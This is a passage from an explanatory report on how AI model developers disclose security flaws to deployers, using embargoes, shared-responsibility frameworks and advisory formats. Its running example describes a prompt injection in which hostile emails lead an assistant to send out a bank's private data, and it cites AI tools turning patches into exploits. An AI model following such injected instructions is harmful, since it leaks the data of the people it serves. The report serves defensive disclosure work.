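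FLARE-AI does not route reports to deployers. The tags it uses for routing could also support subscriptions, so that a bank could sign up for notices about the model version it uses, and the publisher of a derivative model could sign up for notices about its parent. The developer would no longer need to know who the subscribers were. But public subscribers could not receive the raw reports, which may contain working attacks, so someone would have to write a safe version first. People would also have to know which model they depend on before they could subscribe.

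### Reach in the running example

Suppose that 92% of the developer's API accounts have a working contact address, the two cloud platforms forward the notice to 80% of their customers, and the developer can reach the publishers of 60% of the declared derivatives. For simplicity, suppose also that each derivative has a separate publisher and that nobody appears under two routes in the table.

| Route | Recipients | Reached | Missed |
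|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | 40,000 | 36,800 | 3,200 |
| Cloud platforms | 15,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Declared derivatives | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Total | 58,000 | 50,600 (87%) | 7,400 |

The API accounts are the largest group among the 7,400 missed, but probably not the most urgent, because the developer's mitigation already partly protects them. The mitigation does not reach derivatives or platforms that run their own copy of the model, so an extra day spent persuading a platform to forward the notice may do more good than a day spent tracking down old billing contacts.

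The true reach is probably lower than 87%, because the total of 58,000 includes only declared derivatives. If another 3,000 derivatives were undeclared and the developer could contact none of their publishers, it would reach 50,600 of 61,000 recipients, or 83%. Its reach among derivatives alone would fall from 60% to 30%. The total also excludes companies that downloaded the weights and run them privately without publishing anything.

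## Who must tell whom: developer, cloud platform and enterprise customer

A developer is clearly responsible for notifying customers of its own API when a flaw affects them. Responsibility is less clear when a bank uses the model through a cloud platform, because the developer knows about the flaw, the platform knows how to contact the bank, and only the bank knows what its assistant can do. Published schemes for dividing up AI security work define protection duties much more precisely than notification duties.

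### Shared responsibility with a third party

Cloud companies split security work with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The cloud company secures the data centres, machines and networks, and the customer secures whatever it builds on them. The split depends on the product, so a customer that rents bare servers has to secure far more than one that buys a finished application.

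Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* extends the idea to AI with three layers. The platform layer includes safety controls and the environment that hosts the model, which the provider typically secures. The application layer is the product that connects to the platform, including its data sources and plugins. The usage layer covers what people type into the product, as well as the customer's acceptable-use rules and oversight of the system. The customer's share of responsibility depends on whether it buys a ready-made product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, or builds its own on Azure.

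This division is between Microsoft and its customer. When another company developed the model, that developer is a third party, and its training decisions shaped how the model behaves. The platform and the customer can filter that behaviour but cannot change it at the source. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* notes that the cloud provider did not necessarily build the model, and advises organisations that use third-party models to find out whether the provider remains responsible for the model's integrity. This is good advice, but it means every customer has to ask separately.

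### CoSAI's five layers

In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards organisation OASIS Open, approved a more detailed scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework has five layers, one of which belongs to the model's developer. Its main rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party.

CoSAI's worked example is a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data from a database after a prompt injection. The developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for listing its known weaknesses in the model card. The cloud platform is accountable for isolating customers from each other, which limits the damage. The company that built the chatbot is accountable for checking inputs and restricting which data the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deployed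 it is accountable for classifying that data, deciding what the chatbot may see and having incident procedures ready. CoSAI expects that without this division, the developer would blame the configuration, the cloud provider would blame its customer, and the application team would blame the model.

CoSAI is vaguer about warnings. It expects developers to "publish and maintain model version and vulnerability disclosures" but names no recipient and sets no deadline, so a post on the developer's website would probably be enough. It expects platforms to notify customers of incidents on the platform and to set service levels for their part of the response, but it does not list forwarding a developer's disclosures among their duties.

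The documents that CoSAI suggests customers require from their suppliers leave the same gap. For developers, the minimum is model cards, training-data documents, bias evaluations, results of staged attacks and an inventory of software components. A bank could collect all of these before signing a contract and still have no arrangement for learning about a flaw the developer discovers a month later.

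CoSAI's tables for different types of cloud service are less useful for a bank using Bedrock. They divide each layer between a "customer" and a "provider", but on Bedrock "provider" covers both AWS and the model's developer, so the bank can't tell from the tables which of them owes it a warning. When a company runs downloaded weights on rented servers, CoSAI gives it "complete responsibility for model safety and security". This is hard to reconcile with the chatbot example, in which the developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection.

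Monitoring falls mostly to whoever runs the model. CoSAI makes the company that serves the model responsible for checking outputs, and holds organisations accountable for monitoring how their own staff use AI tools. A developer may therefore be able to spot attacks on a platform where it runs the model itself, but not on Bedrock.

According to CoSAI, AWS had not published a shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026. For Google's Secure AI Framework, CoSAI suggests an exercise in which an organisation decides who owns each risk, such as prompt injection or model theft, who shares it, who installs and verifies the controls, and who may accept the remaining risk. The exercise has no role for telling other organisations about the risk, so a company could complete it and know who is responsible for a flaw without having assigned anyone to announce it.

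### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names recipients. The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Its three main roles are Developers, who create or adapt a model or system; System Operators, who embed or deploy one; and End-users, who are the employees and UK consumers who use it. A bank that runs an assistant on someone else's model is a System Operator.

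The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the code's wording on notices. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Customers can cite its precise provisions in contracts, though adoption does not make the standard law.

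| Situation | Wording | UK code | ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot resolve a threat | "shall be communicated to System Operators so they can threat model their systems" | 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 |
| System Operators learn of such a threat | "shall communicate this information to End-users" | 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 |
| Developers issue a security update | shall "notify System Operators of the security updates" | 11.1 | 5.4.1-1 |
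| System Operators have security news for users | "shall proactively inform End-users of any security relevant updates" | 10.2.2 | 5.3.1-2.2 |
| System Operators plan to change the model | "shall communicate their intention to update models to End-users" | 7.4 | 5.2.3-4 |

Threat modelling a system means working out how someone might attack it. The provision on unresolved threats is the most useful of the five because it applies when no patch exists, which is common for models. The UK government recommends that warnings about unresolved threats describe the risks, their potential impact and what recipients should do. Developers should also share their test findings with System Operators and help them respond to model changes, for example by offering previews and versioned APIs.

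In the running example, both provisions addressed to developers seem to apply. The injection still succeeds 2% of the time after the mitigation, so the developer has not resolved the threat, and the mitigation is a security update. The developer should therefore tell the 40,000 API customers about both the injection and the partial fix.

The wording fits less well when a developer discovers a flaw and expects to fix it in three months. The developer could argue that this isn't a threat it "cannot" resolve, and it has no update to announce yet. Customers would then hear nothing during the months when they are most exposed. Neither the code nor the standard sets a deadline for warning customers or specifies how serious a threat must be to require a warning.

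The code also leaves a gap for people who publish derivative models. Anyone who adapts a model is a Developer under the code, but Developers owe their warnings to System Operators, so someone who fine-tunes a model, uploads it to a hub and never runs it in a product is not a named recipient. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, describes a software company that trains an open model further and then hosts it as a fraud-detection system. That company is both a Developer and a System Operator, so it should receive warnings about the original model. The publishers of the 3,000 declared derivatives in the running example probably include both kinds.

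It is also unclear where cloud platforms fit. The UK government counts businesses that deploy models for others under contract as System Operators, but considers companies that sell models without developing or deploying them unlikely to be in scope. A platform that hosts the model looks more like a System Operator than a seller. ETSI strengthens that reading by adding "ongoing maintenance" to the definition of a System Operator and leaving out the passage about sellers.

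Even so, a platform that counts as a System Operator has to warn End-users, who are employees and consumers. The bank that buys access is another System Operator, and no provision requires one System Operator to warn another. The bank is entitled to a warning from the developer, but the developer may not have the bank's contact details.

Both documents also cover only security. Sotiropoulos treats misuse of AI systems as out of scope, though he expects some of the same controls to help. The provisions may therefore not cover a jailbreak that lets a bank's customers generate abusive text, or an update that makes a model less accurate with no attacker involved.

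The duty to pass warnings on to End-users is broad by comparison. Read strictly, it requires the bank to tell everyone who uses its assistant about each threat the developer cannot resolve. Employees could respond by not letting the assistant read emails from strangers. The bank's customers could do much less, and a detailed description might help some of them exploit the threat. A short notice saying which feature is off and why would probably be better for customers.

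### When a promise about breaches is not enough

Contracts for hosted services commonly require the provider to notify customers of security incidents and personal-data breaches, partly because European data-protection law requires companies that process personal data for a customer to report breaches to that customer. These terms usually wouldn't cover a flaw that nobody has exploited, because it involves no break-in or stolen data.

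Suppose the developer in the running example measures the injection on 1 March, protects its own servers a week later, and gets a corrected copy of the model onto a cloud platform on 29 March. For those four weeks, the bank's assistant on that platform follows 12% of the hostile instructions it reads, so an attacker who sends ten malicious emails will probably succeed at least once. Until an attack succeeds, nothing has leaked, so a promise to report only breaches doesn't entitle the bank to hear about the weakness.

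Such a promise may not help much after the leak either. The assistant used permissions the bank had granted to read the bank's emails, and sent some of them to a stranger. Nobody broke into the developer's servers or the platform's, so depending on how the contract defines an incident, the two companies may not owe the bank a notice. They may not even know about the leak, in which case the bank would have to discover it from its own logs.

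Promises about model changes don't solve this problem either. A customer that learns that a new version is available, or that an old one will be retired in six months, can plan its testing. But unless the notice mentions the injection, the customer has no reason to hurry or to check what the old version did.

A promise to disclose flaws has to depend on what the developer knows. The developer could agree to notify the customer within a fixed number of days after confirming a vulnerability that requires customers to act or reassess their risk, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The contract should also name a security contact on each side and require the notice to identify the affected versions and dates. If the customer uses the model through a cloud platform, the platform also needs to promise to forward the notice, because the customer's contract may be with the platform alone.

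The published schemes leave these terms to the parties. CoSAI sets no penalties for a party that fails in its duties, and advises organisations to cover consequences and remedies in their contracts. It also suggests updating supplier contracts in the first month of adopting its scheme and testing coordination with suppliers in the third month. Sending a practice notice about an imaginary flaw would quickly show, with little effort, whether the platform forwards notices.

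The UK government recommends, in the sixth of its code's thirteen principles, that developers and System Operators check that their cloud contracts support compliance with "the above requirements". The duty to communicate unresolved threats appears earlier in the code, so it may be covered, but the duty to announce security updates appears later, in the eleventh principle. A customer that wants the platform to pass on both kinds of notice should name both in its contract.

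### Control of the product and knowledge of the flaw

Developers can reasonably argue that customers should do most of the work of limiting harm. An injection can leak private data only if the product can access that data and send it out, and the customer decides both. Restricting the assistant's access also protects against undiscovered injections, which a notice cannot do. CoSAI supports part of this argument. In its chatbot example, the application's own controls should have kept the chatbot from accessing the personal data.

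The argument becomes stronger as products act more independently. CoSAI holds the user or organisation mainly accountable when a person starts each action. When the software carries out plans after approval or under supervision, accountability moves to the application's developer. For highly autonomous agents, the supplier of the agent software shares that accountability. The organisation must still set the agent's limits. A bank that lets its assistant send replies without review has removed a check that might have caught an injection, and it can't blame the model's developer for that decision.

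Customers reply that they cannot manage a risk nobody has told them about. They may know in general that models are vulnerable to prompt injection, but not whether attacks succeed against their version 12% of the time or 0.1%. A bank might accept the lower rate for an assistant that reads email and reject the higher one. It cannot easily measure the rate itself without the attack text, and it has no way of knowing when the developer added a mitigation or which platforms received it.

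Enterprise customers also bear many of the consequences. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline refused to honour what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares, and a court ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Because the airline was held responsible for its chatbot's statements, the case shows why a deployer would want to know about a model's weaknesses, though it did not involve a security flaw or a developer's failure to warn.

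These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The customer controls the tools and data, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for limiting harm. But it can set sensible limits only if it knows roughly how the model fails, so the developer still needs to inform it. A general warning in a model card may be enough for a bank that already assumes every email could be hostile and gives its assistant no way to send anything out. A bank that allowed more access because earlier tests looked good needs to know that the results have changed. The developer should notify both, because it usually cannot tell which kind of bank it is dealing with.

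### Who does what in the running example

The table applies CoSAI's and the UK government's assignments to the three routes in the running example, and fills in the rest based on who can do each job. The middle column assumes that the platform runs its own copy of the model.

| Task | Developer's API | Cloud platform | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developer, with reports from customers | Developer tests the model; platform and customer watch for attacks | Each publisher, if it tests; whoever runs the model |
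| Fix | Developer, so far only partly | Developer supplies a correction; platform installs it | Each publisher |
| Notify deployers | Developer | **Nobody assigned to forward the notice** | **Nobody assigned to tell publishers** |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Developer and customer | Platform and customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Search logs | Customer; developer for any logs it keeps | Customer; platform for any logs it keeps | Whoever runs the model, if it keeps logs |
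| Warn end users | Customer | Customer | Whoever runs the product |

The two gaps affect 18,000 of the 58,000 recipients (31%), the same recipients the developer's mitigation does not reach. The gaps also affect the rows below them. For example, a bank on a cloud platform can filter emails, search its logs and warn its users, but it has little reason to start until it hears about the injection.

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per activity suggests that when a model is offered through a cloud platform, the developer should write the notice and the platform should deliver it. A developer with two cloud partners needs to agree on this split with each of them before it discovers a flaw, because it will have little time to negotiate afterwards.

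Publishers of derivatives have usually agreed to a licence but have no service contract with the developer. Only the developer can realistically tell them about a flaw, because at first nobody else in the chain knows it exists. Each publisher then has to warn the people who use its version, including anyone who has built another derivative from it.

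## Private early warning or public advisory

Once a developer knows who is affected and who will deliver the notice, it has to decide whether to tell everyone at the same time. Pre-notification means telling a chosen group about a vulnerability before the public advisory. The group promises to keep the vulnerability secret for a period called the embargo. Software projects have done this for years, and a model developer could borrow many of their rules.

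### Three schemes from software

Most people get Linux through distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, and each distribution has to ship its own fixes. Their security teams share a private mailing list called linux-distros. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules and names 20 members. Whoever reports a vulnerability to the list must propose a date for making it public, no more than 14 days away and preferably less than seven. On that date, the reporter must post enough detail on a public list, oss-security, for everyone else to fix the problem. The reporter can hold back a working exploit a little longer, usually up to 30 days.

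Members may use the information only to prepare fixes for their users or, in rare and extreme cases, to protect their own most essential servers. They can't tell their customers, or even colleagues who aren't working on the fix, and they can't quietly ship the fix early. A member that leaks the information must tell the reporter and the list immediately, then investigate how far it spread.

To join, a distribution needs at least a year's record of releasing security fixes within ten days of publication, because a slow distribution's users would gain little from an extra week. Openwall also turns away distributions that only rebuild another one, unless they can explain how early notice would let them release fixes sooner. The members do include a team from Rocky Linux, a rebuild of Red Hat's system. Many publishers of derivative models would fail a similar test, because they would have to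 wait for the original developer's corrected weights.

Hosting companies rely heavily on Xen, software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical server. Xen Project's *Security policy* sets a target of two working weeks between the private advisory and the public one, but the project publishes immediately if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The private advisory list is open to public hosting providers, vendors, distributors and organisations that run at least 300,000 virtual machines.

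Hosting companies run Xen themselves, and the project normally lets them install the fix on live servers during the embargo. They can tell customers only that an issue exists, what its reference number is and when details will be published. A company that has to reboot its servers can therefore explain why without describing the flaw. A cloud platform that runs its own copy of a model is in much the same position.

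Xen used to admit only large hosting providers and vendors of widely deployed software to its early-warning list. Xen Project's *Security disclosure process discussion update* proposed dropping both size requirements, and Xen widened eligibility in May 2013. In late September 2014, while a serious flaw called XSA-108 was under embargo, Xen added 24 organisations to the list in five days, which suggests that news of the flaw had spread. Xen Project later acknowledged that the embargo had raised difficult questions about early deployment, sharing between members and applications to join. The list now has about 75 names.

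Microsoft runs the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) for companies that sell security products. These companies write rules that block attacks, so their customers have some protection before they install Microsoft's patch. MAPP has more than 100 partners, according to Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025). Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement, build their protections in-house and may not sell attack tools.

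Microsoft gives its most experienced partners five days' notice of its monthly security release, and others 24 hours. Partners with a legal duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties get only six hours' notice and no proof-of-concept code (code that demonstrates an attack). A small invitation-only group also helps Microsoft test its guidance.

After a suspected leak in 2025, Microsoft restricted access to MAPP, its early warning program, for partners with reporting duties. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft told MAPP partners about vulnerabilities in its SharePoint servers on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first observed attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Some experts concluded that a partner had probably misused the information. The timing is suspicious, but attackers could have found the flaws themselves, and Microsoft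 declined to disclose the status of its investigation.

Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to several Chinese companies. A spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) said the limits apply in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to their governments. An AI developer with customers in those countries would face the same problem, because those customers can't promise to keep a vulnerability secret if the law requires them to report it.

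### What exists for AI models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could help a developer find out that a jailbreak of a competitor's model also works on its own model. How much the members share is unclear, and an agreement among developers does not entitle a bank that uses their models to a warning.

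Some early-access groups give members an AI model for finding flaws in software before attackers have an equally good one, but membership doesn't entitle them to hear about flaws in the model itself. The 40 members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, were the only organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to members of a trusted-access programme.

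AI companies in a CVE Program pilot must notify a supplier of any vulnerability they discover in its products before disclosing it publicly. If the supplier is not a CVE Numbering Authority and no other authority has acted, the AI company can assign a CVE number and publish the record after 72 hours.

There is no well-known example of an AI developer publishing a pre-notification list for deployers, with entry conditions and an embargo period. OpenAI's retirement emails and Anthropic's promise to tell governments about significant jailbreaks don't give deployers early warning of a flaw. Some large customers may have private terms that provide such warning, but a smaller company would have no way of knowing about them or asking for the same treatment.

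### Who gains from a head start

Early warning works best when a few recipients can protect many people. In the running example, 15,000 customers reach the model through two cloud platforms. If the developer warns only those platforms, and both install a correction or a filter before attackers learn about the injection, all 15,000 customers benefit. Similarly, a bank can protect a million users at once by stopping its assistant from reading outside email.

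A private early warning leaves everyone who is not on the list exposed without knowing it. Large customers are the obvious candidates for a list, so they would get a safer product first, while small deployers and publishers of derivatives would wait. The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, asks who should be on such a list when the whole world runs the software. He also claims, without evidence, that all early-disclosure lists leak because governments would not otherwise allow them to exist.

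Opening the list to smaller companies, as Xen did, makes it fairer but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is then 1 − 0.995^n, which is about 5% for 10 recipients and 39% for 100.

| Recipients | Comparable group | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
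| 2 | Cloud platforms in the running example | 1% |
| 20 | linux-distros | 9.5% |
| 75 | Xen's list | 31% |
| 100 | MAPP, at a minimum | 39% |
| 200 | A larger list of deployers | 63% |
| 1,800 | Publishers of derivatives the developer can reach | Over 99.9% |

In practice, some recipients are more likely to leak than others. A developer would probably admit the companies it trusts most first, so the next 180 might each pose a higher risk than the first 20, and the risk for 200 could be higher than 63%. A recipient with a legal duty to report vulnerabilities may be almost certain to pass the information on. The chance of a leak also grows with time. If the 0.5% is a weekly risk, the chance of a leak among 20 recipients is 9.5% over one week and 18% over two.

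Leaks may also have a common cause. For example, an attacker who breaks into the mailing list's server gets every message, however careful the members are. If leaks tend to happen together in this way, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same average risk per recipient, but removing a few careless members would do little to make the list safer.

A leaked notice does less harm if it omits the attack text, but even advice to turn off email reading in a particular model version gives attackers a hint about where to look.

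### Embargoes under strain in 2026

The leak calculation covers only people on the list, but someone outside the list can also end an embargo early. Dirty Frag is a pair of Linux vulnerabilities that can give an ordinary user full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April, but also submitted patches to the mailing list for Linux networking development. On 7 May he told linux-distros and proposed a five-day embargo. It lasted four hours, because a third party published one of the flaws and an exploit for it that same day. Kim responded by publishing everything, with the distributions' agreement.

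According to the blogger jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), someone had noticed the public patch and worked out what it was for. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* instead blames third parties who had found the same class of vulnerability themselves. No distribution had a patch ready, but on either account none of them had leaked anything, and better vetting of list members would not have helped.

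The extent of the resulting harm is less clear. The Decoder reports that Microsoft confirmed active exploitation within 24 hours. But *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports only that Microsoft had seen "limited in-the-wild activity" that might have involved either Dirty Frag or an earlier flaw called Copy Fail.

AI tools make it easier to spot a security fix in public code. jefftk gave Kim's patch to three language models, and all three identified it as a security fix. When he removed the description and left only the code change, one model rated it as certainly a security fix, one as likely and one as unlikely. He ran each test once without a control group, so this is weak evidence, but an attacker could make many more attempts. He favours very short embargoes, partly because a second researcher reported one of the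 Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Kim did.

The Decoder also describes two examples from the security researcher Himanshu Anand. He reported a flaw in an online store and found that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. This is a reason for shorter embargoes, since a flaw that many people can find won't stay secret for long. He also used a language model to turn a patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. If attackers can do this so quickly after a patch is published, early warning becomes more valuable to those who receive it, and being left out becomes more dangerous.

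Despite these cases, the typical embargo has barely changed. Openwall (2026) recorded 139 reports to its private lists from January to October, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. The median for 2025 was 6.99 days across 79 reports, according to Openwall (2025). The monthly median fell to 2.14 days in September 2026, but that month had only nine reports, and the median rose to 5.03 days in October.

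The median doesn't reflect some serious failures. A week after Dirty Frag, another Linux flaw became public less than four hours after reaching the list, although the reporter had planned to wait six days. Other embargoes ran well past the 14-day limit. The longest lasted 58 days, for a report described as "AI slop" in the eventual public post. The lists also handle reports about some AI software. In March, they received one about a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, which became public 14 days later.

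The number of reports may be a bigger problem than the length of embargoes. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on oss-security, Jeremy Stanley (2026) describes handling reports for several large open-source projects. So many arrive that his teams increasingly break embargoes by accident, before giving deployers enough warning. Developers also use public AI services to help with embargoed reports, which shares the confidential details with another company. Making reports public immediately would let more people help with fixes.

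Stanley's colleagues defended embargoes, arguing that some AI services promise to keep customers' prompts private, that new information takes about six months to reach a public model, and that finding the same flaw with AI takes time and money. Stanley settled on avoiding embargoes unless necessary.

Another participant, Willy Tarreau, had predicted that embargoes would end, and he now leaves unneeded details out of his public fixes so that he can release them quickly. Yves-Alexis Perez replied that this also hides security fixes from people who build on the software, so they miss some of them (quoted in Greg KH, 2026). Without a private list, those people depend on a clear public notice.

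Publishing before a fix exists has drawbacks too. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative sent six reports of Linux-related flaws to maintainers and public mailing lists in October 2026. One came with a working exploit. Four days later, several flaws still had no fix in any released kernel, though nobody had reported attacks. The security company Sysdig recommended some precautions, such as unloading a vulnerable file-sharing component where it wasn't needed. Deployers of a flawed model are often in a similar position, with no complete fix but some features they can switch off.

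### What carries over to a hosted model

The linux-distros embargo exists mainly to give 20 organisations time to prepare their own fixes. When only the developer can fix a hosted model, the developer's API customers have nothing to prepare. The developer can mitigate the vulnerability before telling anyone, then notify all its customers together. It doesn't have to publish the fix, so an attacker can't read it as Anand read the React patch. At most, the attacker can see that the model now responds differently.

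Independent discovery is as much a problem for models as for software, because anyone with an account can look for the same injection and no private list can stop them. Models often take longer to fix, which gives others more time to find the flaw. A developer can reasonably keep it secret for a few days while installing a filter, but waiting months to train a better model would leave customers exposed to anyone else who finds it. The first mitigation in the running example still lets 2% of attempts through, so customers need to hear about the flaw well before a complete fix is ready.

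As with Linux, publishing a fix for released weights can help attackers find the flaw. They can run the old and corrected versions and look for inputs that affect only the old one. This is probably harder than reading a short code change, but anyone still using the old weights should hear about the flaw by the time the corrected version is published.

### Choosing for each route

The routes can't have completely separate timetables, because a notice to 40,000 API accounts is effectively public. Suppose again that the developer measures the injection on 1 March, protects its own servers on 8 March and can't get a corrected copy onto the cloud platform until 29 March. Notifying API customers on 8 March would alert attackers while the platform's copy was still vulnerable.

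The developer should therefore tell both platforms on 1 March, under embargo, and set one public date. Fourteen days, the linux-distros maximum, is a sensible limit for the embargo, so the public date should be 15 March at the latest. The platforms can use that time to install a filter, even if the corrected model isn't ready. If someone leaks the flaw or starts exploiting it, the developer should publish at once.

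The developer doesn't need a private list for its own API customers, because they have partial protection from 8 March and all get the notice on the public date. If both platforms have protected their copies by 8 March, the developer has no reason to wait until the 15th.

Platform customers have the strongest claim to early warning, because they depend on someone else to install their protection. The developer could ask the platforms to warn the 20 or so customers whose assistants can move money or send out private data. Including the two platforms, there would be 22 recipients and, on the earlier assumption, a 10% chance of a leak. That risk is probably worth taking if the notice recommends restrictions and leaves out the attack text. The developer should publish the conditions for getting early warning and base them on potential harm and ability to act quickly, so that a small company with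 a dangerous product can qualify. The other platform customers should get the public notice on 15 March even if the platform's correction is two weeks away, because they can switch off email reading in the meantime.

The developer should rely on the public advisory to notify publishers of derivative models. A secret shared with 1,800 publishers would almost certainly get out, and most of them couldn't prepare a fix during the embargo. A publisher might deserve early warning if many other models descend from its own and it can test and retrain quickly. The developer should publish the advisory on the public disclosure date even if corrected weights aren't ready, and shouldn't release those weights before that date.

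## Writing and publishing the advisory

An advisory identifies a vulnerability, the affected versions and the steps recipients should take. A model developer can reuse most of the standard format for software advisories. But some fields need different contents for a model, because they were designed for products where every release has a version number and a flaw is either present or absent.

### The fields of a software advisory

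ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure, lists 16 elements of an advisory (ISO, 2018). Some identify the document, including its identifier, title, date and revision history. The core elements are the affected products, a description of the flaw, its impact and severity, and the remedy. The rest include the intended audience, credit to the finder and contact details. According to ISO (2020), one of the main goals of disclosure is to give users enough information to evaluate their own risk, so an advisory should do more than tell them to update.

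CSAF is a machine-readable format for advisories, which lets a customer's tools compare each advisory with a list of what the customer runs. OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) Version 2.0* defines the format, and ISO has since adopted it as a standard.

Under CSAF, developers should list exact versions wherever possible. OASIS's *15 Best Practices for a good Security Advisory in CSAF format* (2022) warns that checking a product against a range of versions can be complex and error-prone. An advisory can also identify a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the hash matches but the filename doesn't, users should trust the hash. OASIS recommends including a CVE number but doesn't require one, and developers can enter their own tracking number in a separate field. They can therefore use CSAF for model flaws that will never get a CVE.

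CSAF sorts remedies into five categories:

- A vendor fix is an official fix, and readers may assume that it fully resolves the problem unless the advisory tells them otherwise.
- A mitigation reduces the risk without resolving the problem.
- A workaround is a configuration that avoids exposure.
- "None available" means that there is no remedy yet. If a fix is in development, OASIS recommends giving an expected date.
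- "No fix planned" means that the vendor will never fix the problem, often because it no longer supports the product.

### What the fields become for a model

| Usual field | Contents for a model |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Exact name of each pinned version, hash of each released weight file, and dates of exposure |
| Affected or not | Success rate, number of attempts and test conditions |
| Fixed | Success rate after mitigation, and where the mitigation applies |
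| Workaround | Limits a deployer can set on what the model reads and does |
| Signs of exploitation | Behaviour to look for in logs, and the period to search |
| Related products | Types of derivative tested, with results |
| Details withheld | What the developer left out, why, and when it will reconsider |

Dates matter because customers of a hosted service may not know which version they were using. In an October notice about a flaw in its hosted AWS MCP Server, AWS listed the affected versions as "not applicable", according to thenote.app's *AWS Latest Bulletins 中文* (2026), a Chinese mirror of AWS's bulletins. AWS's notice about Athena, its hosted query service, is a better example for model advisories. In it, AWS gives the date of the fix, reports that nobody had accessed customers' metadata through the flaw, and says customers don't need to do anything. A model developer could offer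 similar reassurance about its own API if it had kept the logs, but not about Bedrock, where it has no logs.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Suppose that the developer in the running example measured its 12% by making 500 attempts, of which 60 succeeded. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n the number of attempts. This gives 12% ± 2.8 percentage points, or about 9% to 15%. If 10 of 500 attempts succeeded after the mitigation, the rate is 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 4%. (This second interval uses Wilson's method, because the simple formula is unreliable near zero.)

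Even a perfect test result doesn't prove that the developer has fixed the flaw. If an attack fails in all 500 test attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

The interval also covers only chance variation between attempts. A different wording of the attack, or an assistant with different tools, could give a quite different rate. In the advisory, the developer should therefore describe the product it tested, the product's settings and how many wordings of the attack it tried.

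CSAF has no field for a success rate, so the developer has to put it in the free text. A model that follows 12% of hostile instructions and one that follows 2% both count as "known affected", so a customer's tools will show no difference. The developer should also list its partial protection as a "mitigation", because customers could reasonably take "vendor fix" to mean that the injection no longer works.

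The workaround should rely on a control that is more dependable than the model's own judgement. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) is a good example. It describes how attackers could get around the read-only mode of a tool that connects AI assistants to a database. AWS told customers that this mode was only a "best-effort safeguard" and that the real boundary was the permissions of the database account. Similarly, an advisory about prompt injection should tell customers that a filter will miss some attacks, and that removing the assistant's ability to send messages will limit the damage from those attacks.

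### How real notices compare

CVE-2026-4372 is a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. A model's configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code, even if the user had not turned on the setting that allows such code. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reports in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that it affects versions from 4.56.0 up to but not including 5.3.0, and only when the optional kernels package is also installed.

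The official entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* in the US government's vulnerability database, is less precise. It covers all versions before 5.3.0 and doesn't mention the kernels package. GitLab repeats this range in its scanner's database, so customers on older versions, or without kernels, will get alarms about a flaw that doesn't affect them. Listing too many versions is safer than leaving out an affected one, but false alarms waste time and make people less likely to act on the next alarm. By contrast, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), about an earlier flaw in the library, briefly states the condition for an attack: the victim must convert a malicious model file.

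NVD advises upgrading to 5.3.0 or later. Upgrading doesn't help anyone whose machine has already run an attacker's code, and the flaw was open for about six months before the fix. A fuller notice would also tell users to search their downloaded configuration files for the field that NVD names as the trigger, and to replace any passwords and keys on a machine that has loaded a file containing that field.

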